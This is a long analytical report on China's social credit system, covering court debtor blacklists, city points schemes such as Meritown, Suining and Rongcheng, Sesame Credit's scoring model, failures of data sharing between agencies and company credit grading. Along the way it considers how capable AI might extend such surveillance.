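Refusing a ticket is already instant, so AI could hardly speed it up. Finding debtors and their money is slower. Courts already work with more than ten agencies on this, including the police, the central bank and the civil aviation authority, and in 2025 they set up a unified online platform to detect hidden assets, as Cao reported in *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* (2026). Capable AI could search bank transfers, company filings and travel records, doing for millions of cases what a few officers did for Wang. It would catch more people who hide money, but courts still could not collect from those who have none.

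AI could also ease the courts' staff shortage, which the Supreme People's Court partly blames for irregular enforcement. Software might draft listing decisions, review repair applications and find people whose names should have been removed months ago. The hardest decision is whether a debtor is unwilling or unable to pay, and a system with access to the debtor's full finances might well make it more accurately than an overworked clerk. The court insists in its work report that AI may only assist and that judges alone are responsible for their judgments, although this policy could change.

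None of this would make the list a tool for suppressing dissent, because listing depends on a court judgment. To punish critics in large numbers, the courts would need judgments against them, or the leadership would have to add a new ground for listing. The leadership could have done that at any time in the past ten years without better software, since a booking system treats every blocked identity number alike. AI would matter more if it chose the names. A program that read people's messages and marked the disloyal could send thousands of identity numbers a day to ticket systems that can already block them.

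## City points schemes

A court can blacklist a debtor only after a judgment. Points schemes gave local officials more freedom, since a city could deduct points from residents for lawful behavior without a court ruling. These schemes also come closest to the popular picture of social credit.

Most Chinese cities never ran a points scheme. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 19 of about 330 cities had a scheme that combined rewards and punishments. Fan Liang of Duke Kunshan University counts 41 cities with systems at some stage of implementation and 38 more with pilots. The two counts probably use different definitions. The schemes also varied widely. Weihai used 2,800 items to calculate a score, while Nanyang and Yulin each used fewer than 30, so residents could lose points in one city for something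 that another city ignored.

### The rulebook in Meritown

The best evidence on how such a scheme worked comes from *Trusting by Numbers*, a paper by the sociologist Liu (2025) and Akos Rona-Tas. They studied a county-level city of about a million people in northeast China, which they call by the pseudonym Meritown. Its scheme was a national model and tracked a wider range of behaviour than any other in the country, so a typical city's scheme went less far. Meritown may be one of the cities that appear below under their real names.

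Liu and Rona-Tas worked mainly from the city's 2019 rulebook, along with 45 other local documents that mention credit. Their fieldwork ran from 2019 to 2022 and included observation in three communities and more than 100 interviews with residents and officials. They checked the rules against two databases of Chinese laws and regulations to find out which ones merely repeated the law. Their percentages are shares of rules, not of cases, so a penalty that officials imposed every day counts the same as one they never used.

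A local government office ran the scheme under the joint supervision of the city's party secretary and mayor. Every adult had a score tied to their national identity number and started with 1,000 points, which put them in grade A. The eight grades ran from AAA down to D. Of the 389 rules, 124 added points and 265 deducted them. Residents could gain points through donations, volunteering, government work, honours and reporting problems. They could lose points for political, economic, disorderly or immoral conduct, for defying authority, and for a group of other, unspecified offences.

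Most rules simply changed the total. But 71 severe offences lowered a person's grade at once, whatever their points.

Social credit does not use machine learning to generate scores, according to Rogier Creemers, who teaches Chinese law and governance at Leiden University. Meritown could have calculated its scores in a spreadsheet.

### One teacher's score

Take an invented public school teacher in Meritown during the Covid-19 pandemic. The point values below are real.

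| Event | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the scheme in grade A | | 1,000 |
| Gives private lessons for money | −20 | 980 |
| Goes out without a mask | −10 | 970 |
| Does 50 hours of volunteering | +10 | 980 |
| Joins the city's disease control work | +100 | 1,080 |

Suppose 1,080 points earn the teacher an AAA, and a court then convicts them of drunk driving. Their grade drops straight to B, regardless of any earlier volunteering.

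The weights were odd. Helping with disease control earned as many points as 500 hours of ordinary volunteering, and twice as many as a resident lost for abusing a family member. City officials had added that reward in an emergency, when they needed helpers. A high score might therefore mean only that someone had joined the latest campaign. A score of exactly 1,000 was no more informative, since the person could have done nothing of note or done good and bad deeds that cancelled out.

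The exact number of points earned by volunteering is unclear. At 2 points for ten hours, 50 points would take 250 hours, but the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions also reports that 300 hours earned 50 points. The rulebook may have treated long service separately. Either way, a resident who lost 50 points would need six to eight weeks of full-time unpaid work to earn them back.

### What the rules added to the law

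Existing laws or regulations already covered 66 per cent of the offences in the rulebook and 83 per cent of the severe ones. For those offences, the scheme mostly added a second penalty. It was cruder because the rulebook fixed the penalty for each act, while a court considers intent and circumstances. The city itself created the remaining offences, which had no basis in existing law. There were roughly 90 of these, including about a dozen severe ones.

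Political conduct made up a quarter of the severe offences, the largest share of any type. Two-thirds of the political offences concerned petitioning, or taking a complaint to a government office. Petitioning is legal in China, but local officials often discourage it, and in Meritown they could cut a person's grade for it. This is the clearest case of political control in the scheme, although it mainly protected local officials from complaints. It would have done little to identify opponents of the national leadership, who have no reason to reveal themselves by petitioning.

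The city could also change the rules quickly. It added more rewards for volunteering during a civic engagement campaign, and penalties for going without a mask soon after Covid-19 arrived. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, counted at least 15 provinces and 19 municipalities that changed their social credit rules in response to the pandemic. In Jiangsu, a rich province north of Shanghai, 24 cities and districts did so within a month. Some changes were lenient, such as longer notice periods for firms at risk of blacklisting because of lockdowns. The speed of these changes matters more for the comparison with authoritarian control than the number of rules, because officials who already have a scheme for litter and traffic can turn it against other behaviour within weeks, without waiting for a new law.

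Meritown monitored its government staff more closely than the public. Most rules applied to everyone (81 per cent of rewards and 67 per cent of penalties), but staff could also lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to clients. They had to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, and from 2020 only volunteering counted towards these. In return, they had more ways than ordinary citizens to reach the top grades.

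Rural residents did worst, with 28 per cent of penalties but only 6 per cent of reward opportunities. Urban residents had 12 per cent of penalties and 48 per cent of reward opportunities. These shares can only refer to rules aimed at particular groups, since most rules applied to everyone. A farmer and an office worker who behaved equally well could get different scores, because the office worker had more chances to earn points.

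### Where the data came from

Banks and agencies such as the traffic police supplied some of Meritown's records. The city relied on the staff of village and residential committees to report everyday conduct, such as how people disposed of their rubbish. It therefore had much better information about traffic offences than about how people treated their neighbours.

Liu's dissertation on the city, *Governing Everything*, concludes that the scheme did not give the state a clearer view of its residents. Agencies produced data only about certain groups and for selected purposes, and they shaped it to look like evidence of good government. The dissertation compares the result to a zoo, which shows a visitor little about animals in the wild. Liu (2025) went further in *Metricocracy*, a talk on a planned book, and described widespread fabrication. Liu watched officials produce the data, so this is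 serious evidence against the idea that a score lets a state see everyone, though it covers only one city.

Residents graded AAA got perks such as a discount on their heating bills, while those graded D faced police monitoring. People could appeal their scores online. Police monitoring is a heavy penalty for a score that could include invented entries, though it is unclear how many people ever fell to grade D.

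### Suining prints its residents' scores

Nearly a decade before Meritown's rulebook, Suining, a poor county in Jiangsu, had tried a similar scheme. According to Knight, growth had slowed, and the county's party committee partly blamed the residents, whom it called "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious" in a book it published in 2009. Officials consulted the public first, collecting 5,000 questionnaires and revising the plan 19 times. A software company in Shenzhen reportedly built the system for 800,000 yuan, or about 110,000 US dollars.

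Here, too, everyone started with 1,000 points. The rules listed 29 acts. Having more children than the law allowed cost 35 points, a traffic violation 50, and spreading misinformation or libel 100. Residents with more than 970 points were in grade A and those below 600 in grade D. One traffic violation was therefore enough to lose an A, while dropping to a D would take more than four of the heaviest penalties. The county planned to use the grades when deciding on licences, government contracts and welfare.

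Collection began in January 2010. In March, officials published the first results online and on the front page of the local newspaper, with names, addresses and total scores. The results listed 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, including unpaid taxes, running a red light and having a second child. Officials were proud of the scheme and gave interviews to *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for its investigations, but the paper attacked the scheme. Other critics compared the ratings to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupiers had issued in China during the war. Many pointed out that hardly anyone in the county seemed to have heard of the scheme.

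According to Knight, Suining County then reformed its points scheme, although English-language accounts often report that the county shut it down. Officials dropped some of the deductions but kept the exact changes secret from the press.

A later pilot in the same area was much gentler. It covered farmers in a village, a town and Suining County, and was meant to reduce poverty. Officials named 565 people trustworthy and 38 untrustworthy. The trustworthy people could use a special credit line at a local bank, and they got free health checks and discounts on haircuts and cinema tickets. It is unclear what happened, if anything, to the other 38.

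### Rongcheng before the restrictions

Rongcheng's scheme became the one that foreign reporters visited. About 740,000 adults there each started with 1,000 points, according to a press report in a hearing file of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). They lost 5 points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for an award from the city. An office of eight people ran the scheme.

A local entrepreneur told the reporter that drivers now stopped at pedestrian crossings, at first from fear of losing points and later out of habit. The points may have had this effect, but drivers also faced ordinary traffic fines, and one resident's impression is not enough to tell the two effects apart. More consistent policing might have mattered more than the points.

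In Rongcheng's villages, scores partly reflected gifts and relatives' military service. The South China Morning Post found that one village gave a resident 30 points for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan to the meeting room, and 10 points each to two people with a son serving in the army in Tibet. High scorers received more rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee, which also praised them on its notice boards, so a household that could afford a large gift could buy a better reputation.

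### Scores that residents choose

Other cities ran schemes more like a shop's loyalty card. Digital Asia Hub published an account of visits in spring 2019 to Xiamen and Fuzhou, in the coastal province of Fujian. Both cities offered residents an opt-in score from 0 to 1,000, based on public-sector data. The company Xiamen Information Group developed and ran Xiamen's version, the Bailu score.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, looked at two of these voluntary city scores. People with 600 points or more could borrow shared bicycles without a deposit, pay less for the subway and get faster service at government offices. Nobody lost a basic service because of a low score. In each city, less than a third of the population had engaged with the scheme.

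Low uptake also limits what a government can learn from the apps. People with good records who want cheaper subway rides will sign up, but anyone with a reason to avoid the state's attention can stay out, so a voluntary score will hold the least information about the people a controlling government would most want to find.

Suzhou, a large city in Jiangsu, runs one of China's best-known schemes, Osmanthus Points. Knight explains that it scores people out of 200 on basic information, social security payments and entries in their credit files. At first it also counted blood donations and volunteering hours, which later became controversial. Residents scan their identity cards at a terminal to see their score, and can use the points to borrow books without a deposit or get discounts on public transport and at tourist sites. There was talk of showing the score to drivers on the ride-hailing platform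 DiDi before they accepted a passenger, but this apparently never happened. If it had, the points would have affected how strangers treated one another, which is much closer to the popular picture of social scoring than the scheme's actual rewards are.

### Rewards yes, penalties no

Chinese legal scholars did much to reduce the penalties. The China Story summarises their argument that credit should concern finance or compliance with the law, and that a minor transgression such as eating on the subway has very little to do with either. They also objected that blacklists restricted citizens' rights without justification.

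In July 2019 the NDRC ordered that cities could use personal scores to give rewards but not to impose penalties. The order left some room for interpretation, since a city could argue that losing points only meant losing a chance of rewards. Meritown was still deducting 10 points for a missing mask during the pandemic. When a benefit is scarce, there is also little difference between rewarding some people and penalizing others. If high scorers go to the front of a queue at a government office, everyone else waits longer. Nesta similarly argued that in the voluntary schemes a low score is itself the punishment, because it shuts people out of the benefits.

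Social credit drew more criticism during the pandemic, when local governments used it to enforce mask-wearing and firms risked being blacklisted for defaulting on contracts and loans because of lockdowns. In December 2020 the central government issued stronger guidance. It reserved blacklisting for severe violations of laws and regulations, and threatened to abolish the pilots of local governments that did not comply. Over the following years, cities cancelled most of their experiments or quietly let them lapse. In May 2022, MERICS likewise found that pilots which used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law required had either ended or become voluntary.

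Rongcheng kept its scheme, but by mid-2022 its rules made participation fully voluntary and covered far fewer kinds of behaviour. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more. A few visiting journalists cannot measure a whole city's opinion, but one would expect residents to stop caring once they could ignore the scheme without losing anything.

### What is left in 2026

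The March 2025 guideline still allows reward-only scores, and an NDRC action plan from June 2024 included further work on points incentives. Knight's thesis, also from March 2025, describes five cities in Jiangsu that run points schemes, including Suzhou. Liu said in November 2025 that the Meritown system persists, mainly because it helps officials' careers, but the fieldwork behind that judgment was done several years earlier.

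On this evidence, some cities very probably still run points schemes in 2026 that offer perks but impose no formal penalties. The number is uncertain because the counts of 19 and 41 cities do not reflect later closures. A city that still punished residents for low scores would be breaking central policy, so it would be unlikely to publicise the penalties. Suining's local government had already kept a criticised scheme going in 2010 and stopped telling the press about it.

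### Would AI have saved the penalties?

The objections that ended the penalties had little to do with accuracy. Even if Suining had recorded every red-light violation perfectly, critics would still have questioned the county's right to rank its residents, and the lawyers would still have said that eating on the subway is not a matter of credit. The 2019 order made no exception for accurately calculated penalties. Better software would not have resolved these objections, and software that gathered more private information would have strengthened them.

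AI might still have made leaders in Beijing slower to restrict the schemes, by giving them information they did not already have. Capable AI could read agency files, complaints and camera footage, and so cover residents the committees never reported on. It might notice suspicious records, such as forty households supposedly volunteering in the same small hall on the same evening. It could also weigh intent and circumstances, whereas Meritown's rulebook treated very different acts as equal. But this is speculation, and The China Story attributes the restrictions to legal criticism, not poor data.

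A government could also use AI to rate people without telling them. Suining's officials got into trouble because they printed names in a newspaper and invited reporters, and a secret rating would give journalists and lawyers much less to attack. But a points scheme changes behaviour only if people know which acts gain or lose points. A secret rating would therefore lose the deterrent effect that officials in Meritown and Rongcheng wanted, and would work more like a police watchlist.

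The restrictions are orders and guidance from the central government, which could withdraw them. If it did, cities would again face the problem Meritown never solved, of finding out what a million people were doing in their daily lives. Capable AI would make that much easier, and a city that once relied on committee staff to report on rubbish could apply all 389 rules to far more residents.

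## Sesame Credit and financial credit scores

Ant Financial's Sesame Credit is the best-known Chinese case of an algorithm inferring trustworthiness from behaviour. Officials in Meritown decided in advance how many points each act was worth, whereas Sesame Credit left much of the scoring to software that looked for patterns in customers' shopping, payments and debts.

Ant built the score partly to reach people banks knew little about. According to Kuo, the central bank had files on 857 million people at the end of 2014, but only about 350 million of them had a credit record. Ant owned Alipay, a payment app with 451 million users in 2016, so it knew a lot about people who had never borrowed from a bank.

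### What goes into the score

Scores run from 350 to 950. Kuo describes some 10,000 variables, which Ant grouped into 70 factors under five headings.

| Heading | Stated weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 35% | Repayments, defaults, length of history |
| Behaviour preference | 25% | Number and value of purchases by product category |
| Ability to pay | 20% | Home, car, savings, spending |
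| Identity | 15% | Employer, occupation, how long someone has kept a phone number or address |
| Personal relationships | 5% | Stability of the person's network, a "credit environment index" |

The China Story describes the last 5 per cent as an aggregate of the scores in a user's network. If the weights divided the 600-point range proportionally, a user's contacts could account for at most 30 points.

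The model is secret. Users see a five-sided chart with no figures, so they cannot work out how much a late bill or a new phone number lowered their score. Outsiders cannot check the stated weights either, and fixed percentages do not describe well how some of the methods Kuo lists work. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the same fact can matter a lot for one person and hardly at all for another.

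### How past loans become a score

Lenders usually build credit scores from records of past borrowers, labeling each borrower 1 for a default or 0 for a loan repaid. A default often means a payment more than 30 or 60 days late. Lenders then collect what they knew about each borrower before the loan, and a program finds the weights for these inputs that best fit the outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the methods Ant used, the weighted inputs add up to a total, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns that total into a probability of default.

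The lender applies the same weights to new applicants and converts each applicant's chance of default into points. It might set 650 points to mean 40 repayers for every defaulter, and add 50 points each time that ratio doubles. An applicant with a 1.2 per cent chance of default, or about 80 repayers for every defaulter, would then score 700.

Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Footprints and Default Prediction*, fitted models of this kind to 46,607 customers of a Chinese online lender, 2.6 per cent of whom defaulted. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. The rate was 64 per cent using bank-card details, which stood in for central bank records, and 68 per cent using the information that borrowers gave about themselves. It was 69 per cent using shopping records from one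 online retailer and 73 per cent using a credit score from another. Using all four gave 81 per cent, compared with 71 per cent using just the bank-card details and borrowers' own information.

Hu and colleagues do not name the company behind the score, and its range of 164 to 605 does not match Sesame's scale. Still, the result is good evidence that online behaviour can help predict default. The comparison probably makes the retailer's score look better than it is, because a list of someone's bank cards contains much less information than a full central bank file.

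Borrowers who often shopped in the early hours, cancelled orders or chose to pay on delivery defaulted more often. The full model's coefficients imply that a borrower with an average 2.6 per cent risk who moved all their shopping from daytime to the early hours would have a risk of about 4.3 per cent. A retailer's score 100 points lower would raise the risk to about 7 per cent. Even then, 93 out of 100 such people would repay, and the share of people wrongly flagged grows when the predicted behaviour is rarer. Hu and colleagues interpret late-night orders as a sign of weak self-control, but a nurse who shops at those hours because of night shifts would get the same predicted risk.

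### Nappies, beer and video games

Much of Sesame Credit's reputation comes from a few remarks by its managers. They suggested that people who bought nappies might seem more responsible than people who bought beer, and that playing video games could lower a score. Citizen Lab's *Cashless Society, Cached Data* (2017) reported that company representatives had also hinted at late-night browsing as a factor, but it did not confirm any of these claims and noted that the scoring was still experimental.

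There is less evidence about the model. The list of 70 factors that Kuo cites includes transactions in categories such as baby products, games, furniture and travel, so purchases very probably fed into the score. The list does not show whether buying a game lowered anyone's score, or by how much.

Hu Tao, Sesame Credit's general manager, said that the link between products and creditworthiness was not so direct. According to Hu, neither a sense of family responsibility nor frequent charitable donations predicted repayment on its own, but people who showed both were less likely to default. This is plausible, since decision trees are good at finding such combinations. It also means that even an honest manager could not have given customers a simple list of what each behavior was worth, like Meritown's.

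### Waived deposits and a deal with the court

High scorers could rent cars, bicycles, flats and umbrellas without paying a deposit. Those with at least 700 points could use their score in place of certain documents when applying for a visa to Singapore. Ant also announced a similar service for Luxembourg at 750 points, but it seems never to have started. People also cheated to raise their scores, and in 2017 a Chinese website reported that 400 yuan, or about 60 US dollars, could buy a much higher score.

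Accounts differ on whether Ant used the Sesame score in its own lending. Kuo writes that Ant used it to set credit limits on its lending products, Huabei and Jiebei, but Yang (2018), in *Does China's bet on big data for credit scoring work?*, reported that Ant had never used it for lending decisions. Both could be right if Ant approved loans by other means and used the score only to set limits. Outside lenders did use Sesame's ratings, including Qudian, one of China's largest online lenders, which used them between 2015 and 2017.

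Sesame Credit's clearest link to state punishment was an agreement with the Supreme People's Court. The court shared its blacklist, and Sesame Credit and its partner platforms applied the restrictions to their own sales and loans. In the first five months, the platforms blocked 130,000 transactions and more than 5,300 defaulters paid up, although some may have been responding to the courts' other sanctions. As with train tickets, the platforms only had to match names and did not need Ant's prediction model.

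Evidence of other government links is disputed. Yang reported in December 2018 that Sesame was among several technology companies sharing data with the NDRC. Fintech Nexus' *Zhima (Sesame) Credit Responds to FT Article* (2017) says the company had denied a year earlier that it gave users' scores or data to third parties, including the government. The sharing may have started after this denial, or covered only users who had agreed to it. Suzhou's government said it was preparing its Osmanthus Points with Ant, but a source close to Ant denied that the company was involved.

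Sesame Credit did not always make clear that joining was optional. In January 2018 it apologised for a small, pre-ticked box that signed Alipay users up to its terms when they opened their annual spending summary.

### Why the central bank refused a licence

Sesame Credit was one of eight companies that the central bank gave six months, in January 2015, to prepare for a personal credit licence. More than two years later none had qualified, and Wan Cunzhi, the official in charge, explained why in Caixin Global's *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System* (2017). Each company wanted to keep its data inside its own business, each belonged to a group with other interests in the customers it rated, and none fully understood the rules on collecting credit information.

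Ant had an especially clear conflict of interest. Its group ran the marketplace, handled the payments, made the loans and rated the borrowers, so it could gain by giving higher scores to people who spent more with Alibaba.

The scores' weak predictive power was a lesser part of the official case. In Kuo's summary, Wan attributed "insufficient product effectiveness" to each company's reliance on its own data. Outside critics gave weak prediction more weight. Liu Xinhai, a researcher at Peking University, told Yang that resolving everything was "too big a burden" for one score. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a US think tank, pointed out that a tax evader might always repay loans.

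These objections are compatible with the findings of Hu and colleagues, who predicted only whether borrowers would repay one kind of loan. The critics doubted that the same score could predict who would return a rented car, keep a contract or obey the law. A political score would require extrapolating even further.

### Baihang and its successors

In early 2018 the central bank instead licensed a new company, Baihang. An industry association under the central bank took a 36 per cent stake, and the eight rejected applicants took 8 per cent each. This was meant to make rivals pool their data, especially on the 460 million people without formal credit histories.

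The rivals Alibaba and Tencent were still refusing to give Baihang their customers' loan data in September 2019, according to a press report summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2019). Shen (2019) reported in *New Credit Bureau Finds Good Data Is Hard to Come By* that Baihang also had trouble with the quality of the data it did receive. Although a central bank body was Baihang's largest shareholder, the two private companies could withhold their most useful records.

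The state increased its control through regulation. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant's planned 37-billion-dollar share sale and made the company restructure. In September 2021 Huabei began reporting its lending to the central bank's credit system. That month the central bank also issued rules that route platform data through licensed credit companies before it reaches lenders, as Zhang Jianhua and Zhu Shiyi explain in *Alternative Data in Credit Reporting* (2023).

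Two more licensed companies, Pudao in Beijing and Qiantang in Hangzhou, have since joined Baihang. In June 2025 the central bank's governor announced a fourth, in Shanghai (Zhang, 2025, *Fourth Personal Credit Bureau Established in Shanghai Exploring New Business Models*). *Shanghai SOE to Lead New Personal Credit Reporting Firm* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports that state-owned firms were to hold at least 70 per cent of it, that it would probably rely on public government data, and that ByteDance and Meituan had declined to take part. The trend is towards more state ownership, but these companies serve lenders, and the Shanghai one was still a plan in July 2025.

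Sesame Credit stopped serving financial institutions and turned to deposit-free rentals and "enjoy first, pay later" shopping. In a piece written after mid-2024, The China Story describes Sesame Credit as unimportant.

### The central bank's files in 2026

The central bank's system has grown much larger than any of these. By November 2026 it held information on 1.1 billion people and 170 million firms and other organisations, and answered almost 20 million report requests a day, according to Caixin's report of a speech by deputy governor Zou Lan (2026). The number of people covered is roughly equal to China's adult population, although a file may contain very little.

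Banks and other lenders must upload their records. The files also include social insurance payments, tax arrears, administrative penalties and court judgments, so they already combine some information from different parts of the state. A lender or employer needs a person's consent to see their report. People can read their own reports for free twice a year and dispute mistakes, and courts have ordered banks to correct wrong entries.

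A late payment normally stays on the credit report for five years after the borrower clears the debt. In December 2025 the central bank announced a one-off exception for overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 dollars) each, dating from 2020 to 2025. If the borrower repaid by 31 March 2026, the system would stop showing the late payment, with no application needed (Yicai, 2026). Economic Daily reported that swindlers soon offered to get around the 10,000-yuan limit for a fee, sometimes with forged official documents.

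The relief makes reports slightly less useful for prediction, since someone who has paid late before is more likely to do so again. The central bank accepted this loss to help people borrow and spend. In October 2026 it was also drafting new rules for the database, meant to improve security, data quality and people's rights, according to Caixin (2026).

### From a commercial score to a political one

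Sesame Credit had the most advanced algorithm of the three main cases but the least state power behind it. Someone with a poor Sesame score had to pay a deposit to rent a bicycle, whereas a court blacklist can keep someone off a plane and a D grade in Meritown could bring police monitoring.

Engineers would first need a different training label to turn such a score into a political one. A model fitted to repayments predicts repayments, and adding more shopping data would not change that. They could use past arrests or police warnings, but the model would then predict whom the police pursue rather than who opposes the government. They would also want messages and social contacts. Tencent, which runs WeChat, holds many of those, while its rival Alibaba holds the shopping records. In 2019 the two companies would not even share loan data with Baihang.

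The legal changes would be simpler to write. The government would have to make scoring compulsory, drop the need for consent and let agencies punish people for a low score. The March 2025 guideline rules out such penalties, but the leadership could reverse it, and it might never apply to a secret police rating. Private platforms could then enforce the ratings, as they did the court's blacklist.

Capable AI would make the missing label less of an obstacle. A language model can rate someone's messages against a written description of disloyalty without first being trained on data about thousands of past dissidents. The ratings would still be hard to check, because most people whom a ministry rated disloyal would never do anything that proved the rating right or wrong. A lender can check its scores against whether borrowers repay their loans.

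## Joining records held by different agencies

A ministry that wanted to rate people's loyalty would need their tax, court, hospital and travel records as well as their messages, and a different body holds each kind. China's social credit system is a useful test of how hard it is to join such records, because the government has spent about twenty years trying to join much less sensitive ones, mainly fines, permits and blacklist entries.

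Its main tool is the National Credit Information Sharing Platform, a central database that the NDRC oversees. Ministries and local governments send records to the platform, which passes some of them on to other agencies. Anyone can look up part of the contents on the Credit China website.

### How a fine gets from Ningbo to Wuhan

Suppose the environmental bureau in Ningbo, a port city near Shanghai, fines a chemical company, and the company later bids for a public contract in Wuhan, in central China. An official in Wuhan can rely on the company's record only if six things go right:

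1. Both cities identify the company by the same number.
2. Ningbo records the fine in a format that Wuhan's software can read, with the date, amount and offence in separate fields.
3. The software attaches the fine to the right company, even if a clerk mistyped something.
4. Ningbo has permission to release the record, and Wuhan has permission to see it.
5. Ningbo uploads the record promptly, and does the same with later ones.
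6. If a court cancels the fine, the correction reaches every copy.

Even a small failure rate at each step would leave many records incomplete or wrong. If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 53 per cent of records would arrive complete and correct. At 80 per cent per step, 26 per cent would.

China has largely solved the first problem. Every citizen has an 18-character identity number. The state also issued 333 million equivalent codes to companies and other organisations in that scheme's first 11 years, according to a Securities Times headline. The last character of each number or code is a check digit calculated from the others, so software can reject most typing mistakes.

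Common formats are much further behind. MERICS found that some of the government's 28 model cities used the official data portal, while others uploaded spreadsheets from time to time, sometimes as news items or even as images, which an ordinary database cannot import. A blue book on credit regulation from October 2026 counted 1,038 published credit standards but still found too few of the right ones, Legal Daily (2026) reported. It said the shortage was holding back data sharing and the mutual recognition of results. The blue book listed 58 national standards for regulating businesses, which cover basics such as how to collect records and label data. Drafting had not begun on some of them.

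### Records that never arrived

According to figures from the consultancy Trivium China, cited by MERICS, only 10 to 25 per cent of the records on various industry blacklists reached the central databases. Even the best-standardised databases were less than 90 per cent complete. MERICS also found a foreign company with a serious offence listed on one official platform but a clean record on another that should have shown the offence.

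Those figures date from 2020. About four years later, The China Story wrote that agencies still did not share information properly, but it relied on the same Trivium report, so it is not independent evidence that nothing had changed. The NDRC's own admission in March 2025 that sharing was insufficient and the blue book's finding in 2026 are better evidence that the problem persists, though neither shows how large it is.

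Reported figures for routine uploads now look much better. In February 2026 departments in Yuxi, a city in the southwestern province of Yunnan, sent the city's platform 10,230 records of permits and penalties, and only six arrived late, according to a bulletin from Yuxi's development and reform commission (2026). Every record met the format rules. But the city was assessing its own work, and these figures don't measure how many records departments never sent. The provincial credit centre checked 40 records from nine local offices for concealment and found none. Even if the 40 were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a concealment rate of up to about 7 per cent.

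The volume of data can hide how little of it is useful. By 2021 Chinese authorities reported 50 billion pieces of credit information nationwide, about 36 per resident. In the model cities, MERICS found at most one or two pieces of actual credit data per person. Officials had apparently met their targets by uploading whatever they had.

Poor data sharing also harms people with clean records. In a survey by the state newspaper China Youth Daily, 84 per cent of respondents were afraid of being on a blacklist without knowing it. The fear is reasonable if one agency can remove an entry while another keeps using an old copy.

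### Bad software and unwilling agencies

Spreadsheets, images, manual entry and incompatible databases are technical obstacles. Fixing them is tedious and expensive, but it doesn't require any official to give anything up. MERICS also described obstacles that better software would not remove. By 2021, 47 institutions had helped shape the system, with partly conflicting aims, and agencies were so reluctant to share data that the government had them sign memoranda promising to do so.

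An agency has several reasons to withhold its records. Its data give it influence, since other departments have to ask for them. It may be blamed for the damage if it shares a wrong record, while a failure to share is often hard to notice. Sharing also costs money, which the central government often does not provide. The China Story lists institutional in-fighting and underfunding among the system's main problems, and doubts that local governments will spend scarce money on such a vague and controversial project.

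Disagreement over what "credit" means can also make a record useless, even if it is transmitted perfectly. Ningbo's environmental blacklist once covered companies that had failed to fix a problem after media criticism, as well as any violation that the environmental department "believes" should be on the list. Other cities had no such rules. Zhengzhou, another model city, put every hospital assigned to Covid-19 patients on its list of especially trustworthy institutions, simply for doing what the government had told them to do. An official elsewhere could not tell what these entries meant without reading the local rules, and there were thousands of such rules across many websites.

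Shenzhen shows that agencies' records can be joined when the agencies have a reason to cooperate. The city's lending platform has combined more than 9.9 billion company records, including business registrations, court cases, taxes, customs declarations, electricity use and loans, Xinhua reported in September 2026. Since January 2022, 970,000 companies have received about 1.03 trillion yuan (roughly 145 billion US dollars) in financing through it. The platform has a clear purpose and 58 banks that want the data, and the city made it the only channel through which lenders can get its public credit data. Companies also usually gain from sharing their records because they want loans. This supports the bureaucratic explanation, though not conclusively, since Shenzhen is also a rich technology hub with better engineers than most Chinese cities.

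### Why the social credit law stalled

A national law could have settled the definition of credit and given every agency the same duty to share. China's legislature put the subject in its plans in 2018, and officials circulated an internal draft in 2020, according to 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*. On 14 November 2022, the NDRC published a draft it had written with the central bank and gave the public a month to comment.

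China Briefing's *Building China's Social Credit System* explains that the draft covered government, business, society and the courts. These are the same four fields as in the 2014 planning outline. Table.Media (2022) observed that much of the wording was closer to a policy document than to a law. According to The China Story, the NDRC seemed to have asked every government body for its wishes and pasted the answers into one text. Daum called the result a "Franken-law". This is probably also the best explanation for the delay, since the drafters left disputes in the text rather than overrule some of the agencies they had consulted.

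Even this law would not have put everything into one file. It had separate rules for financial credit and for all other kinds, according to Pearls and Irritations' *China just announced a new social credit law. Here's what it means* (2022). There was little pressure to pass it quickly, because existing regulations already covered every field in the draft.

The law has since slipped down the legislature's agenda. The five-year plan that NPC Observer (2023) translated put it twelfth among 51 second-tier bills, which the legislature would take up only "when the conditions become ripe". The legislature's 2026 work plan, as amended in April, includes it neither among the 34 bills for review that year nor on the longer list of bills that still need preparation. The next bill in the five-year plan, a law on rewarding Good Samaritans, did make the preparatory list. These plans are not binding, and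 the legislature can add a bill at short notice if the party leadership wants one, but the law will almost certainly not pass before 2027.

Provinces and cities have passed their own social credit regulations. Fujian's 53-article regulation took effect on 16 September 2026, according to Fujian Daily's *Fujian Social Credit Regulation to Take Effect on 16 September* (2026). Chaoyang, a city in the northeastern province of Liaoning, passed one in June. It defines social credit as the state of acting in good faith and meeting legal or agreed obligations "in social and economic activities", which could include almost anything the law regulates. As local definitions multiply, a later national law will have more to undo.

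### Grading companies from A to D

In the meantime, the State Council has started with companies. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026), an English translation of the Council's plan of 29 March 2026, covers two kinds of government rating. The NDRC gives each company an overall grade for how well it follows laws and regulations, and industry regulators give grades in their own fields. Both normally use four levels, A to D, and evaluate companies at least once a year.

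The ratings affect each other. Suppose the NDRC gives a chemical company a D because of unpaid taxes and repeated fines. The environmental regulator must include that grade in its own assessment, at a weight it chooses, and cannot give the company an A however clean its factory is. A low industry grade brings closer supervision, while a high one can bring faster service and help with subsidies.

Agencies must "promptly" send copies of the relevant data to the national platform, so the platform does not depend on each agency answering a query. This requirement is much stricter than a memorandum, and officials who break the evaluation rules can face punishment. But the platform may pass an agency's evaluation results to other departments only if that agency agrees. The NDRC's overall grades are an exception, since the NDRC itself sends them to all the relevant departments.

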